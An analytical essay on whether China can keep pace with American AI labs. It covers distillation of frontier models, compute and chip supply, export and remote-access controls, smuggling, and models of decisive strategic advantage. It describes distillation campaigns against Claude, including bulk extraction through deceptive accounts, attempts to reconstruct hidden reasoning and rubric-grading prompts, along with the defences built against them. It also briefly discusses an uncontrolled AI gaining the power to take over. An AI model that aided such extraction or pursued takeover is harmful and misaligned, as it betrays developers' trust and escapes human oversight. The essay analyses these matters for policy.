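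SCSP criticises the Chinese companies but credits them with engineering gains, and warns that benchmark scores can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation. Its chart of ECI scores shows the gap between the best American and Chinese models falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then rising to nine by November. The agencies say the campaigns had begun by late 2024. A Chinese model had already passed GPT-4 by May 2024, so at least some of the narrowing came earlier, and the gap in points grew while the campaigns were under way. But labs may have distilled American models before anyone noticed, and uneven progress at the American frontier can also change the gap.

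Sceptics also argue that learning from text is inefficient, and that a student model trained only on a teacher's answers never learns what to do after its own mistakes. That hardly matters for a short question. But if the student has a 2% chance at each step of reaching a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in a 50-step task. Reinforcement learning deals with this by training the model on its own attempts, so a follower still has to do such training itself, as Lambert argues.

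The argument is convincing for copied answers, but a teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would give a student model feedback on its own attempts. Other prompts asked for many new practice tasks. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look trivial as text to copy, but they might have been more useful as grades. The student would still need a lot of compute to make the attempts.

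Recent delays suggest that the effect is more than marginal. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly delayed it, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Yet Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that month. It has 750 billion weights, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

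Chip controls limit how good a student model can be more than how much a lab can copy. Training a model of R1's size on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, half a percent of R1's total training compute. The student's pre-training and any reinforcement learning need far more. Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important because extracting abilities on a large scale also requires advanced chips, which is therefore only partly right.

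### American countermeasures

By late 2026 the American companies had done more to stop distillation than Congress had. In October Anthropic reported new safeguards, including a system to detect bulk extraction, limits on suspicious accounts and stronger protection for Claude's written-out reasoning. Zhou relays Anthropic's claim that these cut the reasoning text available to distillers by 90 to 99%. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards meant losing revenue and might disrupt honest customers, and it asked other providers to adopt similar defences so that distillers wouldn't move to them. The three security agencies recommend that companies share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

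The government has been slower to impose penalties. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The export controls in force that month didn't cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

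Several bills would go further:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still waiting to pass in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it and the government to sanction the labs involved.
- A bipartisan bill from October would have the federal standards agency, NIST, develop guidance against distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.
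- A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese companies, or other models substantially derived from them, including through distillation.

The last of these would reduce demand for Chinese models without making them harder to train. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences could reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

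American officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no firm commitment.

### Whether distillation is espionage

Distillation would count as espionage only if it were covert, unlawful and aimed at something its owner keeps secret. A campaign run through accounts opened under false pretences is clearly covert, because the developer doesn't know who its customer is. Chinese universities' distillation experiments were not covert, since the universities described them in published papers.

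It is less clear whether distillation is unlawful. Reuters states flatly that it is not illegal. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models without permission, and OpenAI's forbid it with some exceptions, but breaking a contract isn't usually a crime. Lying about one's identity to get a service might be. American trade-secret law could support either side, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret but allows reverse engineering.

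Distillation differs most from spying in how secret the material is. The developer sells the model's answers, and any permitted customer could have bought the same ones. It is rather like a carmaker using a false name to buy a rival's car, then taking it apart. The rival can fairly complain about the false name, although it had offered the car for sale.

Extracting a model's hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Developers of closed reasoning models often withhold the full reasoning text, partly because competitors could train on it. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A successful attempt would covertly obtain something the owner was keeping secret, and would count as espionage if it was also unlawful. Collecting ordinary answers in bulk probably doesn't count as espionage, even when it involves deception.

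Critics of the American labs would add that they are in a weak position to complain. Johnson notes that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic trained their own models largely on other people's writing, mostly without consent or payment, and still face lawsuits over it. Epoch AI also mentions, without endorsing them, suggestions that Anthropic's models have learned from DeepSeek's outputs. All this may affect who deserves sympathy, but it doesn't change whether a particular campaign was covert or whether its target was secret.

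The strength of the evidence that a lagging country can catch up without espionage depends a good deal on how distillation is classified. If all unauthorised distillation counts as espionage, the short lag of 2026 is poor evidence, because the American government has accused most of the leading Chinese labs of such distillation, and their lag might be several months longer without it. If only the extraction of hidden reasoning counts, much of what the labs gained still qualifies as lawful or at least non-secret learning, and the evidence is considerably better.

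A follower that relies on distillation depends on access to the leader's models, unlike one that learns from published papers. Better security for a lab's weights and documents wouldn't prevent distillation, but the lab could refuse to sell access. Epoch AI expects that leading labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Competitors can't train on the outputs of a model used only inside the company that built it.

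## Computing power, which a follower cannot copy

Papers, open weights and distillation all reduce the compute a follower needs, but the follower still has to get chips for the rest. An AI company uses compute to run experiments that test which ideas work, to train the models it will release, and to serve finished models to users (inference).

A follower that knows the leader's recipe can skip some experiments, mainly the ones that failed for the leader. It must still adapt the recipe to its own data and chips, and pay for its own final training run and for every answer it gives a user. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent heavily on experiments, which suggests that even good access to other people's ideas removes only part of the cost of experiments.

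### The gap between companies

Epoch AI compiled the following figures for 2025, in millions of dollars. The bottom row combines the two kinds of compute and scales the Chinese companies' spending up to a full year.

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All compute, yearly rate | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |

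Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It spent 28 times as much as MiniMax alone and 18 times as much as Z.ai alone. The separate ratios may matter more, because two competitors can easily waste money on the same failed experiment. The Chinese figures come from disclosures required when the companies listed their shares. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and are less certain.

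The gap is smaller for research because the Chinese companies had few users to serve. Anthropic spent about seven times as much on experiments and training as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Z.ai put 95% of its compute spending into research, compared with 60% for Anthropic. But users bring in the money for next year's chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

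The elevenfold gap is for two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai. Alibaba and ByteDance probably have much more compute, so the figure does not represent China as a whole.

### The gap between countries

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably makes Chinese chips look better than they are.

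In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies had only 5% at the end of 2025, but it left out smuggled chips.

By then, smuggled chips amounted to about 660,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's median estimate, or about a third of China's total compute, which puts the total at about two million. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million in December 2025, and Google DeepMind about 1.6 million.

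A Chinese crash programme that took over every AI chip in the country would therefore have had slightly more compute than one American company. Dozens of Chinese developers now share those chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

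### Whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap

A lab with less compute can try to use it better. Epoch AI points out that this closes the gap only if the improvement helps the poorer lab more than the richer one:

effective gap = gap in compute × (leader's gain in efficiency ÷ follower's gain in efficiency)

If a new method makes everybody's compute three times as effective, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

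The follower could invent better methods than the leader. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for ways to save compute, and DeepSeek has found some important ones. A lab with enormous training runs may also be reluctant to risk one on an untested idea. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and rich labs can pay for the best people. OpenAI and Google, which both had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks richer labs are, if anything, more likely to innovate faster.

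Copying the leader's methods doesn't give the follower much of an advantage either, because the leader copies methods too. Distillation helps the follower more, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from, but it probably doesn't save enough computing power to make up for a tenfold gap.

Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it admits that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change this. Such labs could still be only a few months behind. A tenfold compute gap implies a ten-month lag, and if distillation cuts that by about five months, the remaining five are close to several of the lags measured in 2026.

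### How little compute the leading models needed

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that seems to count against this. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many took far less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the training compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

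The pseudonymous writer backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training. But "most" allows exceptions. A reply to that post argued that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that the claim probably covers several of the smaller Opus models.

China has enough chips for a training run of this size. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usually used for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, Horinger could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may be only half as efficient in practice, but the run would still take only about ten weeks.

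The run would need about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek used in its accounts. That is about 3% of what Anthropic spent on experiments and training in 2025. Even ten such runs would leave about two-thirds of that budget for other research.

This helps explain why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods reduce the cost of the final run, but researchers need compute for the experiments that find those methods. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms it had used or how much each had helped. A follower that can afford the final run may therefore still not know which methods to use in it.

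Kaplan's statement partly supports both sides of the espionage dispute. If a frontier model needs only 10²⁶ FLOP, export controls are less likely to stop a follower from training one. But if methods matter more than the size of the run, Aschenbrenner was right that a leader's secrets are valuable, whether or not a follower has to steal them.

### How much of the gap knowledge can close

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe a model that allows a rough calculation of what those secrets are worth. They assume that

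rate of improvement in methods ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *A* is the efficiency of the lab's methods, *E* is its compute for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the quality of a lab's methods then depends only on how much it can experiment.

Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold. If a follower has a tenth of the compute, growing at the same rate, and learns nothing from anyone else, then in this model it is where the leader was 17 months ago, when the leader had that much compute. If the follower instead gets all of the leader's methods as soon as they exist, it is ten months behind.

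By this calculation, perfect knowledge of the leader's methods saves the follower about seven months, whether it comes from papers or spies. The other ten months are due to the shortage of chips. Distillation or stolen weights could shorten those ten months, but a stolen description of a method could not.

The model leaves out researchers, which is a big omission. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one in which progress is proportional to

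labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Starting from the same point, a lab with equally good staff and a tenth of the research compute would then progress a bit more than a third as fast, rather than a tenth as fast. Talented researchers would make up for some of the missing experiments, and an isolated follower would depend less on the leader.

Whitfill and colleagues also find that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of AI agents' time horizon (the length of the tasks they can complete) halves too. They tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and it fit well. But they tested the part about training compute, not the assumption that experiments drive better methods. If that assumption is right, a follower whose chip supply grows more slowly than the leader's falls further behind every year.

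### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its expected output in 2026 with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the leading chip, in 4-bit operations a second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and they are much weaker, so the total computing power it produces is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

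The main obstacle in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, and Huawei has relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips.

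Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese memory production should improve by 2030, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind at least until then.

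Chinese chips compare better on price and for serving users. If an Ascend costs around $20,000, which is a guess, Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But the two may offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth is often what limits a model when it writes answers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

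Most developers would still rather train on Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to the software for Chinese chips, which is unstable, buggy and poorly documented. Developers can put up with it when they have no alternative, but they lose time and money.

### Chips that China buys, smuggles or rents

American export controls have allowed Nvidia to sell China only weaker or specially approved chips, and the rules have changed repeatedly. Official sales stopped for a time in 2025 after Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Nvidia was preparing to export the better H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 at the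 earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them would have equaled one and a half times all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025.

Chinese buyers have also used smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a wide range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

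Banned chips also turn up in ordinary-looking deals. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a contract for 32 of these servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

Renting chips abroad was lawful and much easier. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still pay for time on one in another country. Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, through another company. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials began to map these arrangements after Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe as late as November, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking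 access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

Nvidia had started to limit the practice by then. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company wanted at least 51% of its overseas cloud partners' business to come from non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

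An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before overseas data centres can give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule is meant to stop companies from using the cloud to get round the limits on physical exports, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026).

The rule had an effect before it was in force. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. That money would have rented roughly 2,400 B300 chips for a year at late-November prices of about $7.20 per chip per hour.

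People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's applies to a complete loss of access, which may not happen under a licensing system.

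If Moonshot's models were as far behind on release day as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to its average lag, because it would take longer to replace each model. With less compute, the models might also be weaker. China's lag would grow less if another Chinese lab released a good model between Moonshot's releases, although the rule affects all Chinese labs.

### Why smuggling is not espionage

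Smuggling chips is as covert and unlawful as espionage, but the buyer gets a product that Nvidia sells openly in other countries and learns no secrets about how to train a model. Renting chips abroad involved no secrets either, and until November 2026 it was usually legal.

China's record therefore doesn't show that a follower can stay close by lawful means alone. If Chinese labs lost the third of their compute that probably came from smugglers, and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, they would fall about two months further behind. The record could still support the claim that a follower can do without espionage. Better security at OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't stop chip smuggling, which customs officers and Nvidia's distributors would have to prevent.

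### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics argue that the export controls push China to build its own chip industry. In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei benefits from the controls because they remove its strongest competitor. It overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China after official sales of Nvidia's chips stopped.

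But a country can become more self-reliant and still have less compute than it otherwise would. Epoch AI found that China's share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time, even as Huawei took over the Chinese market. It also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. China has to grow its supply that fast to keep its share, but the number of chips Huawei makes is expected only to double in 2026. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the truth may be that the gap "is actually widening".

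The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 LessWrong post, gave China a very serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China might have its own advanced machines for printing circuits, while American data centres might be short of electricity. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less sure about later years. If AGI arrives before 2030, Chinese chip factories will probably be too late to help much, and China's position will depend heavily on how many foreign chips it has obtained.

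## Whether the lead grows as AI speeds up research

A shortage of chips could also slow a follower's research, because AI systems will do more and more of that research as AGI approaches, and they run on the same chips as everything else. If AI makes progress much faster, a lag of the same length will matter more. At ten times the present speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

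The length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a six-month lead means having agents that can do tasks nearly three times as long. If the doublings came ten times faster, six months would contain 15 of them, and the leader's agents could do tasks about 33,000 times as long. The trend would surely slow before then, but even a small fraction of that gap would be enormous.

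The follower's research would speed up too. Suppose the leader automates its research on 1 January and goes ten times faster, and the follower does the same on 1 July. By July the leader has made five years' worth of progress. What happens to the lag then depends on how the follower covers the same ground:

- If it also goes ten times faster, it needs six months, so the lag stays at six months.
- If it has fewer chips and goes only a third as fast as the leader, it needs 18 months, so the lag triples.
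- If it can copy the leader's results without repeating the research, it may need only a few weeks, so the lag shrinks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

### Whether months could be decisive

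A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, whether or not it does so. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines it as having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how AI might confer such an advantage. A superintelligence could disable an enemy's military command systems, or keep improving itself until no rival could match its owner's science. The essay's author doubts this will happen, because China is behind but not by years. That objection is weak if, as the essay allows, an AI past some threshold might need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence, because a lead of months would then be enough.

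Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AGI would be a rapidly changing ecosystem that competitors can replicate, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard's objection seems stronger. A country with much better software could design better weapons, but it would still have to build them, and its rival might notice the production.

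People also disagree about whether a short period will decide the matter. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that Anthropic has since moved the date to 2028, each time with the warning that the next two years are critical.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Many people who expect AI to develop gradually think that no single project could get a decisive advantage. Others would always be close behind, and they could form a coalition against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against this. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument then runs:

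1. Several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as a lead of 30 years was then.
3. A project can build up such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more.
4. Leaks and spying won't become 10 to 100 times faster, because people, institutions and computer networks will be much the same.
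5. The pressure to earn money won't grow that much either, so the leader can afford to keep its secrets for years.

Kokotajlo concluded there was at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. He worried more about an AI that its makers couldn't control than about a group of people seizing power.

For the first premise, he used the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the whole world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Nobody can test these comparisons, but they are plausible for a country that had a full set of modern weapons.

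The second premise is weaker. Germany in 1939 was ahead of Germany in 1910 in factories, fuel and trained soldiers as well as in ideas. An AI lab 30 years ahead in software is not 30 years ahead in factories, fuel or soldiers, and neither is its country. Faster research would eventually help with manufacturing, but factories take time to build.

Kokotajlo's scenario also depends on very fast progress. The leading companies stop publishing, and the first is a year ahead of the second until spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lag to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast, and for a four-month lag, 90 times.

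### How a leader's secrets add up

The third premise rests on a simple model. Each project makes discoveries, keeps some secret and publishes the rest. It can use its own secrets and everything anyone has published. Since all projects have the same public knowledge, the leader's advantage is the difference between its stock of secrets and the follower's.

Suppose the leader makes 10 discoveries a month and the follower makes 8. If both keep half, the leader adds 5 secrets and the follower adds 4, so the lead grows by 1 a month. Other choices give quite different results:

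| Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Monthly change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Half | +1 |
| Everything | Everything | +2 |
| Half | Nothing | +5 |
| Half | Everything | −3 |
| Nothing | Half | −4 |

In the last row, the leader publishes everything and the follower still keeps half, so the follower gains 4 a month even though it discovers less.

The leader can extend its lead even if it makes fewer discoveries than its followers combined. If the leader makes 10 discoveries a month and five followers make 8 each, the leader makes only a fifth of the world's total. If every project keeps half of its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage over each follower still grows by 1 discovery a month.

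The third row is closest to the situation in 2026, when American labs kept most of their methods secret and Chinese labs published many of theirs. In this model, Chinese openness helps American labs stay ahead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* discusses limits on foreign access that Chinese regulators were considering in July. If such limits also covered methods, and China went from publishing all of its methods to keeping half of them secret, the American lead in the example would grow by 1 a month instead of 5, though Chinese labs would also learn less from one another.

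Kokotajlo noted that the model leaves out two important effects. A project that knows more should also make discoveries faster, which would widen the gap further, and secrets leak, which narrows it.

Suppose a tenth of all remaining secrets becomes public each month. The leader's stock of secrets then levels off at 50 and the follower's at 40, so the lead stops growing at 10 discoveries, or one month of the leader's work. If research becomes ten times faster while the rate of leaks stays the same, the lead levels off at 100 discoveries. That is still one month of the leader's work, but that month now contains ten times as much progress, which is why the fourth premise matters so much.

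Kokotajlo's model also doesn't account for followers that discover secrets themselves, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. If AI also speeds up a follower's research, the follower should rediscover secrets faster. In the example, a tenfold increase in the rate at which secrets get out would bring the limit back down to 10. So the lead grows a lot if followers learn mainly through leaks, and much less if they learn mainly through their own research.

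### Objections about coalitions, leaks and money

Kokotajlo considered the objection that other countries could unite against a secretive leader, share their discoveries and shut it out. He replied that this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project, so one project could still gain a decisive advantage. His conclusion then holds only if "project" includes coalitions, and a lead held by a broad coalition is much less alarming than one held by a single company, as Kokotajlo partly conceded. His first reply is also weakened by open-weight models, which let companies share a lot of their work without meeting.

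Leaks could also keep the lead from growing. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project, and that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. But the Soviets spent much of that time obtaining uranium and building reactors, whereas a thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model the same day.

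A leader may also have to sell its discoveries, and rivals can learn from what it sells. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government could support a project for about five years without sales, citing DeepMind, which was then losing something like a billion dollars a year. Anthropic spent nearly ten times as much on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A private company would find it hard to pay such bills for long without customers, so his assumption is now much less plausible unless a government pays.

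### RAND's economic model

Kokotajlo's model counts discoveries, while *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), models the economies of a leader and a follower once both have AGI. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead keeps reinforcing itself until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time. The leader doesn't need any power to coerce its rival to have this advantage.

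The model follows three gaps between the two economies. The technology gap *x* measures how good each side's AI is, the deployment gap *z* how widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap *h* how much AI its machines can run. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much and a gap of 1.4 about four times as much. If investment adjusts quickly, and capital costs the same on both sides, the gap in income per person, *y*, equals *x* + *z*. After any temporary head start has faded, and with simpler symbols than RAND's, the gaps change each year by

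change in *x* = *a* × *x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = ρ × *x* + *d* × *z* − τ × (any excess of *z* over *h*)

change in *h* = μ × *y* + *c* × *h*

| Constant | What it stands for | Values simulated |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *d* | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *c* | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
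| β | Learning from use, which improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology, which leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Income, which pays for hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The constant *a* matters most to the dispute about espionage. It is negative if the follower learns from the leader faster than the leader's technology improves itself. Published papers, open models, distillation and theft lower it. With an *a* of −0.14 and no other influences, the technology gap halves every five years. *a* is positive if better AI lets the leader improve its AI so fast that the follower can't keep up. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion.

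When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if both of these conditions hold:

*a* + *d* < 0 and *a* × *d* > β × ρ

The first means that the gaps tend to shrink when left alone. The second means that this tendency is stronger than the feedback loop between better technology and wider use. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so that *a* × *d* is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and the gaps eventually halve about every seven years. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the gaps eventually double about every seven years. The follower can therefore keep falling further behind even if it is good at copying and there is no intelligence explosion.

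A hardware shortage limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it can also protect the lead. The leader's higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, more learning and still more income. If *a* is negative, this loop makes the gaps widen when

β × μ > *a* × (*c* + μ)

One of Sytsma's illustrations combines moderate feedbacks with a binding hardware shortage (*a* = *c* = −0.15, β = 0.2, μ = 0.05). The condition above isn't met, so the gap eventually closes, but it would halve only about every 30 years, which makes the lead permanent for most purposes.

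### What the RAND simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table and a head start of 3 to 24 months. The gaps closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps grew more slowly, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

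The length of the head start had little effect on whether the gap closed, and mainly affected how large the gap became when it widened. With quick investment, 46% of simulations reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a two-year one. If these results are right, a government should worry less about whether it lags by four months or eight than about which feedbacks are at work.

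These percentages depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma sampled *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations begin with an intelligence explosion by assumption. Those simulations account for 96% of the cases with a 100-fold gap. Sytsma also says that there is no empirical precedent for the values of β and ρ.

The highest value of *a* depends on a guess about how fast knowledge spreads. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the gain survives as a gap after rivals have copied the rest:

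0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

where 1.4 is the recent yearly growth of software progress on a logarithmic scale. At 0.5, the technology gap would double every 17 months. If only a twentieth of the gain survived, *a* would be about 0.1 and the gap would take nearly seven years to double. Most of the evidence about lawful learning bears on this one fraction.

Sytsma also simulated a follower that acts once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength campaign against the leader's chips, infrastructure and research prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. Even with an intelligence explosion, the 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average. That is much slower than the takeovers Kokotajlo had in mind, but a rival might gain a military advantage long before then.

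### If the leader keeps its best models to itself

Withholding a model immediately changes the measured lag without changing either side's abilities. In the spring of 2026, the forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* estimated the gap at under two months by comparing Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Counting Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally, would put the true gap at about six months.

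The follower would also be unable to distil the model. Distillation saves a follower perhaps five months, so its lag could nearly double if it relied heavily on distillation.

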